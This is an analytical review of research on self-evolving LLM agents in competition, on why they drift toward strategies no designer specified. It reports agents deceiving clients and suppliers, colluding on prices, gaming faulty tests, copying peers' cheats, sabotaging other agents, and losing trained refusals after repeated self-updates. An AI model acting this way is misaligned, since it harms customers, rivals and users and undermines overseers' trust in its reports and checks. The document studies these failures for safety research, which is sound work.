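# Self-evolving LLM agents in competition and the harmful strategies that no designer specified

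## Language-model agents that revise themselves while competing

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, with tools and a memory, to pursue a goal over many steps. It might search a database, draft an offer, send it to a customer and use the reply to decide on the next offer. A self-evolving agent also changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) in response to its results. Much of the work on such agents concerns coding or question answering, where the task stays fixed while the agent improves. In a competitive setting, the agent's payoff depends on how it performs against other agents, which may also be changing.

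Combining self-revision with competition has produced some unwelcome results that nobody asked for. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid against each other for contracts and reported that the agents drifted toward deception even when they revised their strategies without guidance on honesty. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) found that two sellers held their prices above the competitive level more steadily after a second model had rewritten their shared instructions a few times. How much can be concluded from these results depends on what the agents could change and what they were competing for.

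### What an agent can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ_t is the model's weights and Σ_t is the scaffold around the model, which consists of written instructions (the prompt), memory, tools and control logic. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent carries from one task to another must be stored in the weights or the scaffold. An agent also has temporary context, such as a half-finished plan or the conversation so far, but this usually disappears when the task ends, so an agent that adapts to a difficult customer and then forgets the episode has not evolved in the sense meant here.

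Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, use three criteria to define such agents. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must have a lasting effect on how the agent acts, and the system must have some way to start its own exploration or learning. They apply the criteria loosely because full autonomy is still more a goal than the norm, and in most existing systems a person chooses how the agent is scored and decides when updating stops.

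Memory is the easiest part of an agent to change. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the classic example, splits the agent into an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a third model that turns the score and the record of the attempt into a few sentences of advice, which the actor reads before trying again. The weights never change, and the memory usually holds only the last one to three pieces of advice. On AlfWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in text form (finding a spatula in a drawer, chilling a tomato), the agent completed 130 tasks over twelve trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

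Revising an agent's written instructions works similarly but has wider effects, because the instructions apply to every task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps a pool of prompts. It runs one of them on a small batch of tasks, then gives a language model the full record, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model proposes a revised prompt, which enters the pool only if it scores better on that batch. One prompt began as a single line asking for a search query and grew into a page of rules about what to look for and what to avoid. Across six tasks, the method beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for training weights, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

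An agent that can program can also rewrite its own code and tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started from one coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each iteration, an agent reads the logs of its own benchmark results, proposes a feature it lacks, and adds it to its own codebase. The modified agent then takes the coding test. After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes to the agent's code, such as better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own work.

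Weights come last because changing them takes the most computation. One way to change them is self-play, an older method that a backgammon program used in the 1990s and AlphaGo used in the 2010s. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The winning side receives +1 and the losing side −1, and training shifts the weights toward what the winning side wrote. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the player because they are the same network. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, although the games contained no problems of that kind. Without a correction for the two seats' different prospects, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, an unwanted side effect.

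According to Ren and colleagues, updates to weights are slow, expensive and stable, and they affect everything the model does, while updates to the scaffold are fast and easier to undo. Scaffold updates also have a safety advantage, because a person can read a prompt or a memory file and delete the offending line, which isn't possible with weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different list: model, memory, tools and workflow, where workflow is the order in which the parts of a system pass work to one another.

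### The update loop

Ying and colleagues give the cycle of acting and revising a compact notation. Let π_k be the agent's policy after k revisions; in their experiment this is simply a text, the instructions the agent works under. A session of play under π_k produces a record τ_k, which contains the agent's own moves, its opponent's moves and the rewards. Then come two steps:

z_k = f_reflect(τ_k, g)

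π_(k+1) = f_update(π_k, z_k)

The agent reflects on the record, guided by a steering goal g, and produces an insight z_k, which goes into the next version of its instructions. Both functions, reflection and update, are requests to a language model, and z_k may misidentify why the session went as it did. The goal g has three versions: a neutral one that lets the agent reflect as it likes, one that tells it to favour truthful strategies, and one that encourages misleading ones. When the agent changes its weights instead, f_update is a training step and there may be no written insight.

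An imaginary sales agent offers accounting software to small firms, always against the same rival. Its starting policy π_0 is to answer questions and try to close the sale. A customer asks when the system would be running. The agent truthfully answers that installation takes four to six weeks, depending on the state of the firm's old records. The rival promises four weeks and gets the order. The record τ_0 holds both offers and a reward of zero. Reflecting under the neutral goal, the agent concludes that the customer wanted a definite date and got a range, so π_1 adds an ordinary piece of sales advice, which is to name one date early in the conversation.

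On the second turn the agent, working under π_1, has to pick a date. It quotes four weeks and wins the sale. The insight z_1 is that a short, confident date closes sales and that talk of old records slows them down, so π_2 adds that the agent should quote the shortest plausible time and mention conditions only if the customer asks. Nobody told the agent to mislead anyone, and each edit is a fair reading of the record before it, yet a customer of π_2 learns less of the truth than a customer of π_0 did. Part of the problem is that the reward arrives when the customer signs, so τ_1 contains nothing about the fifth week, when the software is still not running. With an honesty-guided g, the agent might have responded to its first defeat differently, perhaps by offering to inspect the old records before quoting.

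The example also shows that an update can rest on little evidence, since the first customer may have chosen the rival on price. GEPA partly guards against this by testing each new prompt before keeping it, whereas the loop of Ying and colleagues adopts whatever the reflection produces. They run the loop only once (K = 1) to isolate the effect of a single revision from that of long-term drift. Their experiment therefore covers the first turn of the story above but not the second, and it does not test whether small changes accumulate over many updates.

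### Three kinds of competition

In SPIRAL's games, the two players' rewards always sum to zero (r_0 + r_1 = 0), so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The bidding contests of Ying and colleagues come close to this because only one bidder can win. A client publishes a request, two bidders each hold a private profile of what they can really do and at what cost, and the client picks one based only on their public statements.

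Repeated markets are different because competing sellers can all do well at once, at their customers' expense. In Tian's market, two sellers each offer one product and repeatedly set its price. Each seller sees its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's price. Customers can also choose to buy nothing.

The third kind is a contest for an audience, in which agents address shoppers, voters or readers and the payoff is the share who buy, vote or follow. This category overlaps with bidding contests, since the client there is arguably an audience of one. But a crowd has less opportunity to question the agents, and its approval may depend little on whether their statements are true.

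The kind of competition largely determines which unspecified strategies would benefit an agent. Two bidders for a single contract have nothing to offer each other, so an agent looking for an advantage will find it in deceiving the client or hampering its rival. In a lasting market, two sellers can both benefit by competing less aggressively.

### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A payoff is the number a participant receives once everyone has acted. Suppose sellers A and B each choose a low or a high price. In each cell of the table, A's profit comes first.

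| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices low** | 5, 5 | 10, 2 |
| **A prices high** | 2, 10 | 8, 8 |

If B prices high, A earns 10 by pricing low and 8 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 5 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. A therefore does better by pricing low whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both sellers pricing low is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is the only one in this table, although both sellers would prefer to price high and earn 8 each instead of 5.

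When the game is repeated, high prices can be an equilibrium even if the sellers never communicate. Suppose each seller prices high as long as the other does, but prices low forever after the other undercuts. A seller who undercuts then earns 2 extra once and loses 3 in every later round. If a seller values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, and no round is known to be the last, staying high is worthwhile when 8/(1 − δ) is at least 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4.

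Real demand is messier than four cells, so Tian computes two reference prices numerically. The Nash price for seller i is the one that maximises its own profit when the other seller also charges its Nash price:

p_i^nash = argmax over p_i of q_i(p_i, p_j^nash) · (p_i/α_i − c_i)

where q_i is the quantity sold, c_i the unit cost and α_i a factor for how strongly customers react to the price. The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' combined profit, as though one firm owned both products. A price above the Nash price is supracompetitive. The agents know neither figure, since both depend on features of the market that are hidden from them.

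### Learning and selection

The sales agent learned: there was one agent, and each version came out of the last by way of a reason. Selection works on many variants at once and keeps those that score well. No reason is necessary. If some variants happen to shade the truth and those variants win more contracts, the population will contain more of them, although there may be no sentence anywhere recommending it. An overseer who relies on reading the agents' reflections would catch the first process more easily than the second. (Even there the stated reason might be wrong, or flattering.)

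Most systems mix the two. GEPA produces variants by reflection but chooses between them by score, and it keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, so specialists survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every variant that still runs and can still edit code, including weak ones, and favours high scorers with few descendants when it picks the next parent. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) have a language model mutate small fighting programs, each of which must beat all its predecessors, so the standard changes every round. In Tian's market, a single optimizer reads both sellers' records and writes one set of instructions for both, which makes them less independent than two competing firms would be. The distinction also affects which terms apply. An evolutionarily stable strategy (one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative) is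 a property of populations, and it is unclear whether a single agent revising its notes counts as a population.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents learn from competition. The agents wrote and revised their own players for twelve games from a Tsinghua University programming contest, competing against 1,920 programs written by human entrants. Each agent had 128 matches against opponents of its choice, with full replays, and 16 rankings against the whole field. Its weights stayed fixed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the games; no model finished first in the other six, most of which have longer rules. In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 climbed from rank 41 to rank 2. Its biggest jump, from 14 to 3, came from deciding to concentrate upgrades on two heroes. Other ideas sent it down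 to ranks 46 and 43, after which it restored its best version and tried something else. The human programs never changed, so the agents did not face opponents that adapted to them.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that more elaborate self-evolving methods do not always learn better, and that the best human players reached higher peak performance than the agents in unfamiliar games. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes improve how they produce them, but that reliably accelerating self-improvement has not been established. Drift like the sales agent's can still occur without acceleration, as long as changes persist.

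### Where such agents are in use

Agents that learn from experience are commercial products in 2026. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", in which the model Claude reorganises its stored memories and corrects mistakes. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* presents a customer's development pattern for such agents as something anyone can copy. Agents also compete and bargain on people's behalf. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that they are already negotiating supplier contracts, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

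Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a smaller but better documented case. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to haggle over it with other people's agents. The company then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its bargaining results more than its instructions did, so rewriting a prompt may have less effect in some markets than the experiments with self-revising agents suggest.

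## What it means that no designer specified a strategy

The sales agent's habit of quoting the earliest plausible date was an unspecified strategy, a way of acting that the designers neither requested nor expressly permitted. Such a strategy is harmful when it leaves someone worse off by means that the law or the rules of the contest don't allow. "Designers" here means everyone who steers the agent: the company that trained the model, the developer who wrote the instructions and the operator who chose what to reward. If an agent's standing instructions don't mention lying but its reflection prompt encourages it, the lying counts as specified.

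### Ordered, permitted, or neither

The bidding experiment of Ying and colleagues includes a version of each case. In the deception-guided condition, they all but order the agent to lie by adding a notice, before it revises its strategy, that strict truthfulness is a disadvantage and that ethics come second to winning. One version of the bidding instructions permits the agent to misstate its costs or abilities if that helps it win. The default version only asks the agent to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, so a lie told under it is unspecified.

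Outside experiments, permission more often comes as a broad instruction, which is harder to interpret because every instruction leaves things out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which carries unstated limits on size and budget. An agent that spent a month's rent on the shoes would have broken no written rule, but nobody would say it had permission. It seems best to count an instruction as permission only when its words lift limits that would otherwise apply. "Win at any cost" does this and "increase sales" doesn't, but reasonable people will differ on phrases in between.

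This distinction is more about evidence than blame. An operator who writes "at any cost" is still responsible for what follows. But if the agent then lies, the instruction alone may explain the lie, rather than the agent's own updates.

### Unspecified and unforeseen

Anyone can read what designers wrote to check whether they specified a strategy. It is harder to establish afterwards whether they foresaw it, because that depends on what they expected at the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and warns that hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable.

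*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which the designers specified a reward but no strategy. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Both teams were penalized for straying too far, but neither was rewarded for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and after 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them.

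The researchers expected the progression to end there. By 380 million games, however, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. No designer had specified any of these uses of objects, but only the last two stages surprised the researchers.

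Ying and colleagues expected bidders to lie in the bidding experiment but did not ask them to. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500. The researchers designed the profiles so that neither bidder meets the requirements and both have a reason to misrepresent themselves. The client's criteria also include whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. Given this design, it is a little generous to call the emergence of deception "spontaneous", as they do. The design also doesn't show how often real contracts put honest bidders in this position.

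Strategies that no designer specified appeared long before language models. Digital-evolution systems apply selection to randomly altered copies of programs or designs, and Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of such systems surprising the people who built them. One comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. An evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

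In another of the stories, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage as the organisms ran and deleting any that had sped up. The editors chose the stories from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows that such things happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

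### Who bears the harm

Losing a fair contest doesn't count as harm here. The seekers who rode boxes left the hiders worse off, but they stayed within the rules of the simulation. The tic-tac-toe player is a better candidate for harm, since it won by preventing its rivals from playing.

Strategies that no designer specified can harm suppliers and customers as well as rivals. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded but all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs. The same model joined price-coordination schemes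 and broke 11 truces. Breaking a price truce betrays the rival who relied on it but probably helps customers, so a misconduct count that includes both making and breaking truces combines acts with opposite effects.

Some harm has no particular target. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. This hurt the agents, and on a real shared system it would also hurt everyone else who needed to use it.

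### Reward hacking, emergent misalignment and misuse

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files holding the correct answers, and after that it and the other candidates received perfect scores.

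Both cases harmed the person who wanted a working program. Shao and colleagues describe a similar problem after release, called deployment-time reward hacking. A service agent whose memory associates refunds with happy customers starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past successes that pointed toward the wrong action. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, followed the record at the expense of users or employers in more than 60% of cases.

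Price-fixing need not fit this pattern, since a cartel can earn its owners exactly the profit they wanted at buyers' expense. Many reward hacks harm nobody outside the laboratory. The tic-tac-toe player's strategy was both a reward hack and harmful to others, because it won by the contest's measure, defeated the purpose of playing and disabled its rivals.

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, typically insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated matters. Shao and colleagues distinguish this from their own subject because researchers choose those examples deliberately, whereas a self-evolving agent produces its own experience. The distinction could blur if an agent stored its successful lies and later trained on them, since it would then be supplying its own bad examples.

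In misuse, a person wants the harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on testing published with the model) separates the model's tendency to take harmful actions independently from its tendency to cooperate with harmful actions by users. A bidding agent that lies because a fraudster told it to is an example of the second. The case is harder to classify when an operator knows the agent will learn to lie and says nothing because the result is profitable. That operator didn't specify the lies but did foresee them, and is hardly innocent.

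### Four hard cases

An operator who tells an agent to do "whatever it takes", as the Vending-Bench prompt does, lifts the usual limits and so permits lying, even if the operator was thinking only of hard work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants in one multi-agent test, but it had similarly been told to optimise a narrow objective single-mindedly.

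The optimiser in Tian's two-seller market was told only to raise profit. That instruction did not specify collusion, just as a company that asks its sales managers to raise profit does not permit them to fix prices. The collusion was not hard to foresee, though, because a single optimiser wrote the instructions for both sellers.

Anthropic also ordered three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged each other's work. The experimenters had specified the conflict but not the sabotage, and the agents could have stopped to ask a human at any point.

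Finally, a developer might train a model on negotiations that reward toughness, and a customer might later deploy it with neutral instructions. If the model then starts to lie, neither of them asked for that, so the strategy is unspecified unless the training reward itself favoured lies. But the model may already have tended to lie when the customer deployed it, in which case later updates only brought the tendency out.

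### Comparisons that would isolate the cause

To blame self-evolution in competition for a harmful strategy, a researcher has to vary the ingredients separately: whether the agent updates, whether it has rivals and whether its instructions permit the harm. That makes eight conditions, which the researcher should repeat with several base models, meaning the language models on which the agents run. Let H be the share of sessions with harmful conduct. The extra effect of updating among rivals, over and above updating alone, is then

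D = (H_after,rivals − H_before,rivals) − (H_after,alone − H_before,alone)

If D is near zero, updating may well be dangerous, but competition isn't the cause. None of the experiments described so far covers all eight conditions, although several cover some of them.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the six models given the default instructions told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any update and in 90% to 98% afterwards, so most of the lying was there from the start. The average number of false claims per session also rose modestly, from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9. Win rates rose far more, from 2–10% to 20–48%. The agents may have learned to lie more persuasively or just to write better bids, but we can't tell which from the frequencies.

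Their experiment has no condition without a rival. A study by Shao and colleagues partly fills this gap, though it tested a different kind of agent and a different harm. Their coding agent had no opponents, yet after three rounds of drawing lessons from ordinary software problems, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Since such a large drop can occur without competition, we shouldn't assume that rivalry explains all of an increase in harmful behavior seen in a contest. Andon Labs did run the same models with and without rivals, six times each alone and four times together, but it compared one model with another, not an agent with its own earlier version.

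Telling the agents in the bidding experiment that they could lie made less difference than one might expect. Before updating, it raised the share of sessions containing a falsehood by four to eight percentage points. After updating, the gap was four points at most, and GPT-5 lied in slightly fewer sessions with permission than without it. This is good evidence that the lying didn't depend on permission. The evidence doesn't cover the comparison of neutral, honesty-guided and deception-guided reflection, because Ying and colleagues ran it only on agents that already had permission to lie. The deception that followed neutral reflection there was therefore not strictly unspecified.

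A researcher who tests only one base model could reach a different conclusion about deception depending on which model they choose. Andon Labs had found deception in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none by Opus 4.8, though that model still took part in some price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the next model tested, which invented a cheaper competing quote to press a supplier.

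Comparisons of this kind show whether a strategy appears under given conditions, but not what sustains it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) shows one way to find out, using a joint task instead of a market. Two agents check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy, and the reward favours acceptance, so they come to approve work that neither has verified. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it with one thing changed. Pairs kept colluding after being told that the reward had stopped. When a newcomer replaced one partner and there was no reward, the remaining colluder still accepted some unverified work, while the newcomer never did. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every history, though partial memory often sustained it. Repairing the faulty channel that had caused the trouble also ended the collusion, and the former colluders then rejected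 planted errors as reliably as fresh agents.

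## How repeated updating can override trained restraint

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and follow an operator's rules. Agents built on these models inherit those habits, which make some actions less likely but don't rule them out, because the model also responds to its prompt. In many self-evolving agents, the prompt includes a growing record of what has worked. If breaking a rule works and the feedback never penalizes it, each round gives the agent another reason to break the rule.

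### Learning from one's own violations and copying others'

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. An agent can learn from its own rewarded violations, much as the sales agent did when an early date won it the order, but it has to try a violation first. An agent can also learn by copying. If it can see what others did and what they earned, it needs only one violator in the group as an example.

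Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily agents copy cheating. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only code written to fool the test could pass, and their instructions forbade such code. When working alone, 7% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These agents were teammates with fixed weights, so cheating can spread without rivalry or retraining, though this result doesn't show whether rivalry would speed it up.

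Vaid also showed the same cheat to some agents as a teammate's work and to others as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents that saw it as a teammate's work copied it, as did 72 of the 84 that saw it as their own. *NormGym* (2026) seems to conflict with this. Its agents had to work out an unstated social rule, and their beliefs about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after others broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. One model kept a false belief through 173 compliant moves by other agents and dropped it only after its own violation. The two findings are compatible if agents mainly learn a method from a peer's successful violation and mainly learn that a rule exists from a sanction. In that case, agents would pick up profitable violations from their peers more easily than restraint, though neither experiment tested this directly.

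Learning how a peer fared may be enough to override an agent's trained restraint. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put twelve models in charge of a company's purchases under a regulation that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Information about how another agent had fared, such as whether it had escaped an audit, was among the pressures that caused large compliance failures. Restraint could also fail without peers or history: Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt added that the fine was $2,400 and detection was unlikely. Without a baseline taken before any update, such a failure could be mistaken for drift from repeated updating.

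Copying counts as drift only if it outlasts the episode, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7.

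### Selection without learning

A population can drift even if no agent in it changes its mind. Suppose that exaggerating bids win 60% of the time and honest bids 40%, and that new agents copy existing ones in proportion to their wins. If x is the share of agents that exaggerate, their share in the next round is

x′ = 0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4(1 − x))

The ratio of exaggerators to honest bidders grows by half every round, and a small minority becomes a large majority within ten rounds:

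| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exaggerating | 5% | 11% | 21% | 37% | 57% | 75% |

The win rates can stay fixed, with exaggerators winning 60% of the time, only if the agents bid against outsiders. If they bid against one another in pairs, the average win rate has to be 50%, and exaggerators increasingly meet other exaggerators. If an exaggerating bid beats an honest one 60% of the time, and two bids of the same kind have even odds, then the exaggerators' win rate is 0.6 − 0.1x, where x is their share of the population. After ten rounds, they make up only about 25% of the population. They still take over eventually, but an overseer has far longer to notice.

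Customers can also do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who each choose a language model and a general attitude for their assistant, and who tend to imitate users with better results. The imitation is imperfect and some choices change at random, so the population fluctuates around a favoured mix without settling on a single type. In a market like this, a scrupulous agent that never updates could still become less common because people stop choosing it.

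### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Once a strategy has spread, it may or may not be able to hold its position. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a test for this in 1973. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to an agent that plays a against an opponent that plays b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative r, either

u(s, s) > u(r, s), or

u(s, s) = u(r, s) and u(s, r) > u(r, r).

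When nearly everyone plays s, a rare newcomer playing r nearly always meets s. Strategy s is stable if the newcomer does worse than s players do in those meetings, or does equally well there but worse than s players do against other newcomers. In the paired bidding contest, exaggeration is stable because exaggerators win 50% of their contests against each other, while a rare honest bidder wins 40% against them. Honesty is not stable, because a rare exaggerator among honest bidders wins 60% of its contests, while honest bidders win 50% against each other.

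Penalties can change which strategy is stable. Suppose clients sometimes catch exaggerators after signing, which costs a winning exaggerator an average fraction c of the prize. Exaggeration stays stable as long as 0.5(1 − c) > 0.4, or c < 0.2. Honesty becomes stable once 0.5 > 0.6(1 − c), or c > 0.167. Between those two values both strategies are stable, and whichever is already common stays common. The population then has a tipping point between the two, so a run of early luck can decide which one takes over.

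Ying and colleagues describe deception in their bidding contests as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that a few honest bidders could not spread among deceptive ones. A single revision by individual agents cannot show this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closer to testing for stability. It measures the average payoff of each type of agent against every other type, with all agents running the model Kimi-K2, and then calculates how a population would change if types with above-average payoffs multiplied. In one game, agents that simply maximised their payoff came to dominate from almost any starting mix. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive types both produced stable states. Whether this process favours deception therefore depends on the game.

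### The Alignment Tipping Process experiments

Han and colleagues tested whether experience could push agents past a tipping point after training had pushed them the other way. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-8B. They trained these models further with GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers), then let results accumulate in the prompt while the weights stayed fixed.

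The agents had been trained to write code when a mathematics problem called for it. Using the code tool cost 0.7 units, while reasoning without it cost 0.2. The agents worked through up to five easy problems, drawing lessons from their record as they went, before they met one of 157 hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
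|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both kinds of training had raised tool use, but after five easy problems it fell below its level before training. The accuracy results are less clear. With 157 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about four points, and the DPO model's accuracy fell to 43.3% after two easy problems, then recovered to 52.2% after three.

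It is also unclear whether the agents were wrong to drop the tool. Han and colleagues give the reward for a correct answer to a hard problem as 5.0 units, but the prompt in their appendix lists it as 1.2. The tool costs an extra 0.5 units, so using it increases net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points at a reward of 5.0, or by almost 42 at 1.2. The GRPO model's tool use fell by 40 points and its accuracy by 14, so if the missing tool explains the whole loss, each abandoned use meant about 0.35 fewer correct answers. Dropping the tool would then reduce net reward at 5.0 but slightly increase it at 1.2. Agents that saw the printed prompt may simply have been maximising reward, as instructed, but in either case only the user is harmed by a wrong answer.

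In each of the collusion game's three rounds, eight agents decide simultaneously whether to collude. Collusion succeeds if at least t of them join, where t is 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each agent starts with one unit of capital. Success multiplies a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplies it by 0.8, while an agent that abstains from a failed attempt keeps what it has. After each round, every agent sees what the others chose and whether collusion succeeded. Han and colleagues had first trained Qwen3-8B on 350 decisions to prefer abstaining.

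Suppose for a moment that abstainers always stay at ×1.0, and let q be an agent's belief that collusion will succeed if it joins. For a single round, joining pays on average if

1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1, which gives q > 0.5.

Capital compounds, however, and one success followed by one failure leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a small loss. For capital to grow over many rounds, the average logarithm of the multiplier has to be positive:

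q ln 1.2 + (1 − q) ln 0.8 > 0, which gives q > 0.55.

In the appendix, however, a success multiplies everyone's capital by 1.2, including that of the abstainers, so joining makes a difference only when fewer than t others join. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.55 still hold, but they now apply to an agent's estimate of the chance that exactly t − 1 others join, given that fewer than t do, so that one more agent completes the group. If an agent expects each of the other seven to join independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed roughly 13% at t = 2, 46% at t = 4, 72% at t = 6 and 91% at t = 8 for joining to be worthwhile in a single round.

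The agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. At a threshold of t = 4, 76.8% of agents without the extra training colluded at the outset, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. At thresholds of 2 and 4, repeated updating then increased collusion from round to round, and the effect of the training wore off. At 6 and 8, early attempts failed, and the same updating reduced collusion, often to nearly zero by the last round. Raising the payoff for success had less effect than changing the threshold. At t = 6, even a payoff of ×1.8, which cut the required belief q to 0.2, was only just enough to start an upward trend in collusion, and only among agents without the extra training.

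Han and colleagues trace one run in detail, with the GRPO-trained model at t = 4. Five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two of the agents that joined later cited the previous round's success in their reasoning. The run illustrates a cascade well, but it was atypical, since at a rate of 35.7% fewer than three of the eight agents would collude on average.

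Han and colleagues print only one prompt for this game, in which each agent must decide whether to invest $1 million in a shared public pool and is told to maximise its final capital. Although "collusion" suggests a victim, the prompt does not mention collusion, contains no prohibitions and does not identify anyone who would lose. The feedback after a success reads "Cooperation succeeded!" The prompt is also garbled, since it requires four investors for success but describes failure as fewer than one. In the traced run, the agents talk about "sharing" or "keeping" information, which suggests that the run comes from another of the seven scenarios. The appendix does not include that scenario's instructions.

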